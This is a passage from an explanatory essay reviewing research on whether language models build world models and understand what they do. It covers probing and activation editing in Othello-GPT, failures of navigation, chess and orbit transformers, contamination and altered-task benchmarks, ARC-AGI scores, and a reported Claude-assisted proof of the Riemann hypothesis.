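Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error rate on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

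The linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong thing. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to read each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time. To see why the labels matter, suppose that owner is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and that turn is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

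colour = owner × turn

where +1 is black and −1 is white. A linear probe can read the owner directly, but it cannot multiply the owner by the turn to get the colour. The network has no need to do that multiplication, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players. Some of its attention heads also look only at the current player's moves or only at the opponent's, as one would expect if it kept track of "mine" and "yours".

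A probe's accuracy can still be misleading if much of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how well a simple method could do if it tracked which player placed each disc but never flipped any. It got 80% of squares right, so the linear probe for black and white, at 74%, provides no evidence that the network works out the flips. Garg measured what a probe adds with

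(probe's accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

With squares labeled "mine" and "yours", the linear probe was 99% accurate against a baseline of 81%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white closed only 45%. Li and colleagues' published error rate would correspond to more than 90% on the same scale, so the result depends partly on how the researcher trains the probe.

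Othello-GPT's success extends to other model designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers also learned mappings between different models' activations and found that their representations of the game were very similar. This similarity is weaker evidence than an edit, because models could share a representation that none of them uses.

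When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between about 3% and 6%. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that looking further ahead is difficult, but choosing a legal move requires no strategy. Two separate predictions, each wrong less than 0.1% of the time, should together go wrong less than 0.2% of the time. The higher rate suggests that the models may understand the game less well than the one-move results suggest, or that something about the two-move set-up may have caused extra errors.

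### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its representation of the board. They chose a square and gradually adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified the disc there as the other colour, then ran the rest of the network from the altered activations. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour, so they repeated the edit in each later layer.

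To score the result, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. With the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they scored the unedited network's predictions against the altered board. On 1,000 positions that could never occur in a legal game, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

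"Which moves would be legal if the disc on E6 were black instead of white?" is a what-if question in Woodward's sense. Nobody could ask Othello-GPT this question about impossible positions through its input, because the model takes only a list of moves and no legal list leads to those positions. Memorized games could not supply the answers.

A step-by-step search for the right adjustment might find some contrived change that affects the output by an unusual route. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used a simpler edit that is less open to this objection:

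new activations = old activations + α × direction

Here the direction is the one their probe found for, say, "E6 is mine", and α sets the size of the change. Edits that changed a disc's colour resulted in 0.10 errors per position. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which resulted in 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) extended these experiments to networks that had learned two games at once. In one variant of Othello, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Edits based on a probe for ordinary Othello worked nearly as well in this variant as edits based on the variant's own probe. Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the tokens that stand for the squares. A single rotation converted the activations for one version into those for the other, so the network's representation of the board does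 not depend on which token names which square.

Some openings are legal in two games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the network's middle layers that controls which game's rules it applies to these openings, and they could switch the rules by steering that mechanism. This comes close to testing what the network would do if the rules were different, but it had already trained on both sets of rules.

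These edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model and uses it to choose legal moves. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Edits to the board still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors per position, so the network probably uses the board alongside other mechanisms.

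### Many small rules

A network could use a representation of the board and still compute that representation with shortcuts. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network gets from moves to a board, and from a board to legal moves, using many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right but sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers then have to correct it. Some neurons respond to the number of moves so far, which helps predict legal moves because edge and corner squares are more likely to be legal late in the game.

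For the second step, Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, about 17 for each square. Neurons in three of the later layers identified three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. The researchers thought it most likely that the whole algorithm is a collection of independent heuristics, but could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact procedure.

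Their findings seem to include both a shortcut and parts of the actual rules. The rule about A4 is a shortcut, since it fails when the usual correlation breaks. A neuron that responds to exactly the patterns that make a move legal implements part of the actual rules. A complete set of such neurons would be a correct procedure rather than a shortcut, even though it would have many parts.

Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that going through a game move by move could take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers and cannot feed the finished board from one move into the same calculation for the next. Any method it learns therefore has to do many checks at once. An ordinary program would also look like a mass of unrelated checks if a computer ran all its steps in parallel. The important question is whether a short description could generate the full list of checks, and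 nobody has shown that for Othello-GPT.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network fits this picture. They used decision trees, which predict a neuron's activity from a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still chose legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees' predictions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

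Singh and colleagues also ablated the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern. In 29% of positions where that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value. The same drop occurred in 9% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The trees had therefore identified neurons that mattered, but in most positions the network could do without them. Singh and colleagues also cite other research that found disc-flipping circuits that do not work by rules of this kind.

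### Good directions from an incoherent map

The experiments on Othello-GPT mostly test whether the network's next move is legal, which can be a very easy test to pass. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes an illegal move only if that column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, the program's choice is legal in more than 99% of positions.

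"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests that use longer continuations. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, a network should accept the same continuations after both. The paper calls this sequence compression, which is unrelated to description length. If the lists lead to different positions, the network should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other, and these should be the continuations that are actually legal after only the first. A model that drops Connect Four discs at random fails the second test completely, because it treats every position alike.

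Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers predicted a possible turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and probes seemed able to read the taxi's current location. But the transformers did badly on the stricter tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the predictions contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The transformers' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

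A person who knows the city can handle a detour by working out where they are and planning a new route from there. The transformers had apparently learned a great deal about common journeys without combining it into one consistent map. Probes could find the location but did not reveal this inconsistency, because a network can represent the current location on most journeys and still treat two routes to the same corner as if they ended in different places.

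The Othello network trained on random games recovered the structure of the game on these measures, but the one trained on championship games did not. Expert players avoid many legal moves, so their games give a network little evidence for distinguishing a bad move from an illegal one.

### Opponents that force mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, went further and searched for games that would make a network fail. They trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves. An opposing program played White and always chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. A network is sound if its reply is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves, and none of the 24 networks met that standard.

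One network, trained on ten million random games, made ordinary predictions that were legal more than 99.7% of the time, but the hostile opponent forced it into an illegal move in 97% of games. A random opponent did so in 67%, and when the network chose the moves for both sides, it made an illegal move in only 17%. A network trained on 16 million human games was harder to force into an illegal move from familiar openings, but after 60 random opening moves the hostile opponent succeeded in 86% of games.

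Soundness is a strict standard, since a single illegal move in any possible game violates it. A person who understands chess can fail it by occasionally overlooking a check. But 20 of the 24 networks failed in most games, even against an opponent that played at random, which is far more than an occasional oversight.

Balogh and Jelasity also found little sign that the networks used the boards that probes could read from their activations. Attacks designed to make the probe misread the board were relatively weak. When they did produce an illegal move, it was usually also illegal on the board the probe read, so the network's activations contained the information needed to rule it out.

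This seems to conflict with the edits to Othello-GPT, but the experiments differ in the layers they targeted as well as in the game. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its move, whereas the Othello edits began in the middle layers and continued to the end. A board representation that has no effect in the last layer might have affected the move in an earlier one. Editing the middle layers of the chess networks would test this.

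### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also governs falling objects and tides. We can therefore answer many more what-if questions with Newton's theory than with Kepler's.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer would make the same advance. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets and suns of different masses, then trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

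They then tested what the network would learn from a small amount of new data. A few examples never determine a single rule, so every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some rules over others. Someone who thinks about orbits in Newton's terms will look for rules that involve masses, velocities and distances. To find out whether the network had this tendency, the researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read the network's activations:

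1. Choose the facts that the supposed world model keeps track of, which for orbits are the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up many small datasets in which the answer depends only on those facts.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Check whether the copies give similar answers to new inputs when those facts are similar, and different answers when they are not.

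The researchers did this with 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different solar systems and different answers for very similar ones.

They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law says that

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network received the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Given the true masses, positions and velocities, a simple method that relied on the two most similar known examples did well.

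Next, the researchers trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers applied the same search to a model that had access to the facts, they recovered Newton's law every time.

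The safer conclusion from the five formulas is that the network's predictions did not follow any one law. The formulas do not show that the network had learned five laws of gravity, because a program that searches for formulas returns its best match even if the predictions follow no formula.

Another difficulty is that a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network could not work out that mass from the orbits, though Newton's formula requires it. The researchers partly dealt with this for our solar system by rescaling the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses and leaves a force that depends only on position. The network still did badly, even though it had learned to predict positions very accurately. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose paths do reveal the masses.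 The formula search then gave a force proportional to m₁/exp(r), which at least weakens with distance but is not Newton's law.

### Boards that are only good enough

Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a similar test on several kinds of network trained on Othello. They randomly assigned each board a label of 0 or 1, trained a copy of each network on 100 labelled lists of moves, and repeated this for 100 sets of labels. A network that learns in terms of boards should give the same answer to two lists that lead to the same board, and should not give consistently similar answers for different boards. They scored the networks on both criteria, on a scale where 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect.

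| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Starting from random weights | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Training on Othello did not make the transformer more likely to learn in terms of board states. The inputs all came from the first ten moves of a game, so the result may not hold for later positions.

The researchers also trained networks to predict the whole board. Some predicted boards contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. This suggests that the networks had learned to group boards with the same legal moves and tracked other differences less accurately.

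Some squares on an Othello board don't affect which moves are legal next but may matter later in the game. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) traced three ways in which training could lead a network to represent a square. The square's state may help to predict the next move. It may also help to predict later moves, because attention can draw on information from earlier positions in the list of moves. Or the network may need to represent the square at other points in the game, and because a transformer uses the same weights at every point, it then represents the square at this point too.

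For squares that did not affect the next move, the direct pressure from predicting that move was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two pressures were positive. The network therefore still learned these squares, but linear probes read them less accurately than squares that did matter, and the gap grew in deeper layers. This uneven representation of the board helps explain why edits could change the legal moves so reliably while the network did badly on new tasks that depended on the entire board.

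### Whether failed transfer shows a missing world model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues think that a network with a true world model should handle new tasks about the same world easily. We often judge people this way. If someone could recite a timetable but could not say which train to catch after missing one, we would doubt that they understood it.

But a system can use a structure for one purpose and be unable to apply it to another. Native English speakers use the subjunctive in "if I were you", yet many would struggle to learn from a hundred labelled sentences which verbs are subjunctive. That wouldn't show that their minds don't track the difference. Training a network on a new task also changes its weights, and the easiest change may bypass an existing representation. A failure to transfer, like a failed probe, is therefore only moderate evidence that the representation is missing.

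It is better evidence that the network lacks a representation it can readily use for new tasks, which is much of what people want from a world model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that networks that scored better on their inductive bias probe also did better on practical tasks, such as judging which player had more discs.

What a failure shows also depends on the world model the researchers had in mind. Kepler would have failed a test on gravitational forces too, but he understood something about orbits. The network could have learned the geometry of ellipses or a set of separate tricks for different orbits, and the force test cannot distinguish between these. If we ask Chen and colleagues' question, "Does S understand T?", the failure counts against the network's understanding of gravitation but is weaker evidence about its understanding of planetary paths.

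### Which tests each network passes

| Network | New inputs | Edited internal state | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, trained on random games | Passes, even with an opening missing from its training | Passes, even on impossible boards | A similar transformer did no better than an untrained one |
| Taxi-route transformers | Pass on ordinary journeys, fail after detours | No result | No result |
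| Chess transformers | Pass in ordinary games, fail against a hostile opponent | No direct test | No result |
| Orbit transformer | Passes on new solar systems | No result | Fails on forces |

The case that Othello-GPT understands is strong for one target, the legal moves in a given position. On a model-based account, the network understands which moves are legal because it represents the board and uses that representation to get the moves right. An ability theorist would give more weight to the first and last columns, and could say that the network can continue games but do little else with what it has learned about them.

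The evidence is harder to combine than it looks in the table, because it comes from different networks. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers, while Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested transfer in one with twelve. The larger network may have had a less complete representation of the board, or Othello-GPT might also fail the transfer test despite passing the editing test. Running both tests on the same network would show which explanation is right.

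The orbit transformer needs the opposite experiment, in which researchers look for a direction in its activations that corresponds to the sun's mass, increase the activation along it and check whether the predicted planets speed up by the right amount. If they did, the network would have a usable representation of mass that it failed to apply to forces. If no such edit worked, that would support the view that the network predicts orbits without representing gravity, though the researchers might also have looked for the wrong quantity, as researchers first did with Othello when they looked for black and white pieces.

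## Why behavioural tests of language models remain disputed

Li and colleagues could test Othello-GPT for memorization because they had made its training data and could leave out every game that began with C5. Outside researchers cannot do this with a commercial language model. Companies train these models on trillions of words from websites, books and computer code, and mostly do not disclose which texts they used. When a model answers a test question correctly, the question may have been in its training data, and the person marking the answer usually cannot check.

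### What right and wrong answers can mean

Contamination happens when a test's questions, or very similar ones, end up in a model's training data. Any test that people publish and discuss online is at risk. But a model can also benefit from its training data without having seen the questions. Millière and Buckner describe sceptics who accept that language models don't just repeat stored text, but think they mostly interpolate, handling cases that closely resemble their training examples, rather than extrapolate to cases the examples barely cover. A system that has learned from falls lasting one to three seconds interpolates when it predicts a fall of two and a half seconds, and extrapolates when it predicts one of ten. Outsiders don't know where the range of a language model's training examples ends.

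Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, discussed this difficulty in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine podcast episode recorded in July. Five years earlier, she had said that AI systems seemed unable to transfer their brilliance to new areas. A system that had mastered an Atari game, for example, had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. Asked whether this was still true, she said she didn't know how to apply the idea of transfer to something "trained on everything".

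A model can also score well without any leak if the questions contain clues. Mitchell describes an AI system that could answer questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer them when researchers left out the diagrams, because some of the wording was correlated with the right answers. Without that control, its score would have looked like evidence that it could read diagrams.

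Failures are also hard to interpret. Sometimes a small change in wording turns a model's right answer into a wrong one, which suggests that its success depended on the familiar wording. But a model with the relevant ability may still fail because it misunderstood the instructions, or because the new version was harder in some unrelated way. Researchers therefore try to change only one thing about a task, which is difficult.

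### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the usual conditions of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they tested two-digit addition in base 9 as well as the usual base 10. In base 9, there is no digit 9, and each digit is worth nine times as much as the same digit one place to its right, instead of ten times. To add 45 and 36 in base 9, one first adds 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two ones. One writes 2 and carries 1, and the answer is 82 instead of 81. A system that had learned column addition could adapt it by carrying at nine, but a memorized list of base-10 sums would not help.

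GPT-4, at the time the strongest model from the company OpenAI, got these scores:

| Base | No request to work step by step | Asked to work step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

When the researchers asked GPT-4 only for the next number after a given one in base 9, it was right 90% of the time, so unfamiliarity with the base does not explain its failures there. Without examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so GPT-4 had probably seen more of them in training, and its success seems to have depended partly on that exposure.

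The worked examples complicate this explanation. There are 5,184 ways to pair two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 examples are far too few to serve as a lookup table. GPT-4 must have been able to apply some method to new sums once the examples had shown it what to do, and its score of 38.6% without them underestimated its ability.

The chess results are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 judged whether four-move openings were legal, and with the usual starting position it was right 88% of the time. When the researchers swapped the starting places of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, even though it correctly answered every question about where those pieces now started.

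Wu, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that an altered task may simply be harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. People might also do worse on unfamiliar versions if short of time. The researchers hypothesize that people would manage with enough time, but they did not measure this. They also found that models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

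In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers that could be solved the same way. They also wrote longer versions and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

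| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was near the top of the range of scores on the new versions, or above it. Contamination would explain this, but the statistics are disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, but critics they cite object that those questions are themselves a sample, so the score could easily have been a few points higher or lower. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences are not statistically significant if the questions are treated as a sample. The drop in scores when an irrelevant remark is added is much too large for the same objection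 to apply.

GSM-Symbolic suggested that language models do not reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. The paper tested models on new versions of maths questions, with different numbers and therefore different answers. Its results rule out one simple version of this idea, that models only store the answers to the original questions. A model that did so would have failed on most of the new versions, but even Gemma2-9b-it got 79% of them right, so it must have been calculating.

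The kiwi mistake, subtracting the small kiwis because a remark mentions them, looks more like a shortcut. School problems seldom include useless numbers, so a model can usually get the right answer by using every number it finds. A pupil who had learned to expect every number to matter might make the same mistake, and without scores from pupils it is hard to tell how unusual it is. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question with the remark left out made little difference to some models but helped some weaker ones a lot.

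Companies have since replaced all these models, so the scores are out of date. Even in 2024, o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem before answering, did almost as well on the longer questions as on the originals. The remark about irrelevant details still led it to a wrong answer more than a fifth of the time.

### Defining a concept and using it

An exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams still work for people because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A model that misunderstands a concept in other ways might pass the exam without understanding the concept.

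To make this precise, the researchers treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* for which the following holds for every interpretation *f* that a human might have:

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has therefore understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers them correctly but misinterprets the concept elsewhere. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

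The researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The "potemkin rate", a measure of these failures, was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both writing and editing them. The classification figure is the error rate doubled, so that 1 would mean guessing. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

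A model could get such questions wrong because it had a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept. To check, the researchers asked models to produce an example of the concept and later asked the same models whether it was one. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03 and 0.04. But in another test, where models wrote questions, answered them and then graded their own answers, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, with a rate of 0.66 against 0.46.

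*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions without being able to apply them. The objection is good, because a person can state something correctly without being able to use it, as Ryle's poor chess player does when he recites every maxim and still plays stupidly. The critique also points out that the study has no human scores for comparison. Its numbers are less reliable, because it halves all three potemkin rates when only the classification rate had been doubled. Its author still accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalized badly.

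Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Their evidence would have been more convincing if they had also tested people who could define the concepts. Even if these people made far fewer mistakes than the models, an ability theorist would not have to call the models' understanding an illusion. Defining a sonnet and recognizing one are different abilities, and the models were better at defining than at recognizing.

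*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026) examines a similar gap in reasoning about other people's beliefs. Suppose a shopper takes a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. A model might correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that she will complain about it before she pays. On one set of questions, a Llama model identified what characters knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted or judged their behaviour only 27.5% of the time. The gap was much smaller on a second set, and on a third, one model showed the reverse.

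Adding examples to the prompt also raised a Qwen model's score on some of the harder questions from 38.0% to 66.5%. The first score, like GPT-4's on sums in base 9, partly reflected how the researchers had prompted the model.

### Puzzles whose rules are new

Altered tasks still resemble tasks that a model has practised. The designers of the ARC-AGI tests try to avoid this with puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover. In *ARC-AGI-2*, which Chollet and colleagues described in May 2025, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to another grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026 the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

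The ARC Prize Foundation launched a different kind of test, *ARC-AGI-3*, in March 2026. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so players must work out what their actions do and what counts as winning. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. In the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

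Sceptics can no longer use these tests to argue that language models are unable to work out unfamiliar rules, but they can still question how unfamiliar the rules are. A new grid puzzle may combine ideas that appear in earlier puzzles, such as symmetry, counting and moving objects. Once a test's format is public, developers can also train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles. Models' scores of under 1% in March give this argument some support, since people could solve the same games without such training.

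If a model practises on similar puzzles and gets better at discovering rules it hasn't seen, it has generalized rather than memorized the answers, even if only within that family of puzzles. To find out how far the ability extends, researchers would have to keep changing the format and record models' first results on each new one.

The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra also show how much a result can depend on the set-up. If the adapted version only removed an obstacle, such as an awkward way of presenting the game, the 70.3% understated the model's ability. If it did part of the task for the model, the 100% partly measures the set-up. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is true.

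### A proof that nobody had written

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the publication Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

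Claude cannot have retrieved this proof whole from its training data, because mathematicians had looked for one for more than 160 years without finding it. Contamination, which can explain a high score on a published exam, cannot explain a correct answer that nobody had written down.

A sceptic can reply that Claude recombined methods from its training data. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model may outperform people because it has seen many examples and learned patterns that people find unintuitive. This explanation fits school mathematics better than the Riemann hypothesis, which had no successful examples to learn from, but Claude very probably learned techniques from proofs of other theorems.

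Human mathematicians learn techniques in the same way, and choosing techniques and combining them into a new proof takes more than a store of old answers, so this reply doesn't show that Claude was memorizing. Mitchell accepts that combining ideas can be creative. Before the Riemann proof, she and her interviewer discussed an AI solution to Paul Erdős's unit distance problem that joined two parts of mathematics in an unexpected way. She called this creative, but it reminded her of a program that Douglas Lenat wrote decades ago. That program produced hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones.

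Claude could not have found its proof by a similar search, with Lean instead of a person checking each complete text. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a shorter version of the proof, which has 76,000 lines. Even with only two plausible choices for each line, there would be 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, or about 10²²⁹⁰⁰. Block's table, which was already impossible to build, held only 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

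A search is much easier with feedback along the way. If someone could tell after each line which of the two choices was right, 76,000 lines would take at most 152,000 attempts. Lean provides only part of that feedback. It can confirm that a step follows from earlier ones, but not that the step helps prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a search could produce valid but useless steps forever. Claude and Alpöge must have had some way of choosing which intermediate results to aim for.

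The sceptic's best remaining question is how much of that choice was Alpöge's. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof is the joint work of a person and a model.

Mitchell tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was watching the questioner's face for a sign of when to stop. A human collaborator can give such signs unintentionally, though a proof checker cannot. But Hans only had to notice when to stop tapping, and signs like that could not supply thousands of lines of valid mathematics. Guidance can therefore explain the proof's direction but hardly its contents. Researchers could test how much the guidance contributed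 by giving the same hints to a weaker model, or by giving Claude other open problems without a guide.

### Mitchell and her opponents

Mitchell gave her interview before the Riemann proof, but her position doesn't depend on models failing at mathematics. She told Quanta Magazine that there may be no single notion of real understanding, and mentioned a philosopher who had distinguished 25 types. She prefers to speak of dimensions of understanding. For example, a chatbot may write a coherent short story and then fail in strange ways when asked about it. Deep understanding might mean understanding along many dimensions at once.

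On this view, even the Riemann proof could show great ability along one dimension and little about the others. Mitchell compares AI's success in mathematics to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to mastery of other fields. The comparison is weaker now because Deep Blue was built only for chess, whereas general language models write prose and software as well as proofs. But her main point is that people must test each ability separately, and she is right that a proof is no evidence of how well a model understands a story.

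Others draw broader conclusions. Millière and Buckner cite researchers who saw "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models as early as 2023. Steven Strogatz, the mathematician who interviewed Mitchell, said mathematicians would have considered the AI's connection between two branches of mathematics "an aesthetic high point" if a person had made it. He expects AI systems to take over making new discoveries "very soon".

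Millière and Buckner reject one common argument for scepticism, which they call the "redescription fallacy". The argument is that because language models learn by predicting the next token, predicting tokens is all they do. This ignores later stages of training, which reward other things, such as helpful answers. It also confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but animals also see and remember things.

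Refuting a bad argument against understanding is not evidence for understanding. Mitchell and Strogatz also disagree less than their tone suggests, since Strogatz is talking about discovery and Mitchell about understanding. They could agree about every result so far and still disagree about whether a system that makes mathematical discoveries understands mathematics.

### Which claims of memorization survive

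Language models do more than give back stored answers. This was already hard to deny in 2024, when GPT-4o solved 95% of school problems with new numbers, and stored answers cannot explain how a model produces a proof that did not exist before.

Contamination can still explain a model's score on a particular test. Success on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that a model's score on a published law exam is genuine. Researchers have to check each test separately, with new questions or with controls such as leaving out the diagrams.

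Correct answers to new problems also don't rule out the claim that models rely on shortcuts, because shortcuts can produce such answers. The models that Nikankin and colleagues examined used a bag of heuristics to solve sums they had not stored. A long proof is much less likely to come from shortcuts alone, since one invalid step would make it fail. But Lean checks only the finished proof, so Claude may have used many unreliable rules to come up with ideas and discarded the ones that failed, much as mathematicians work from hunches.

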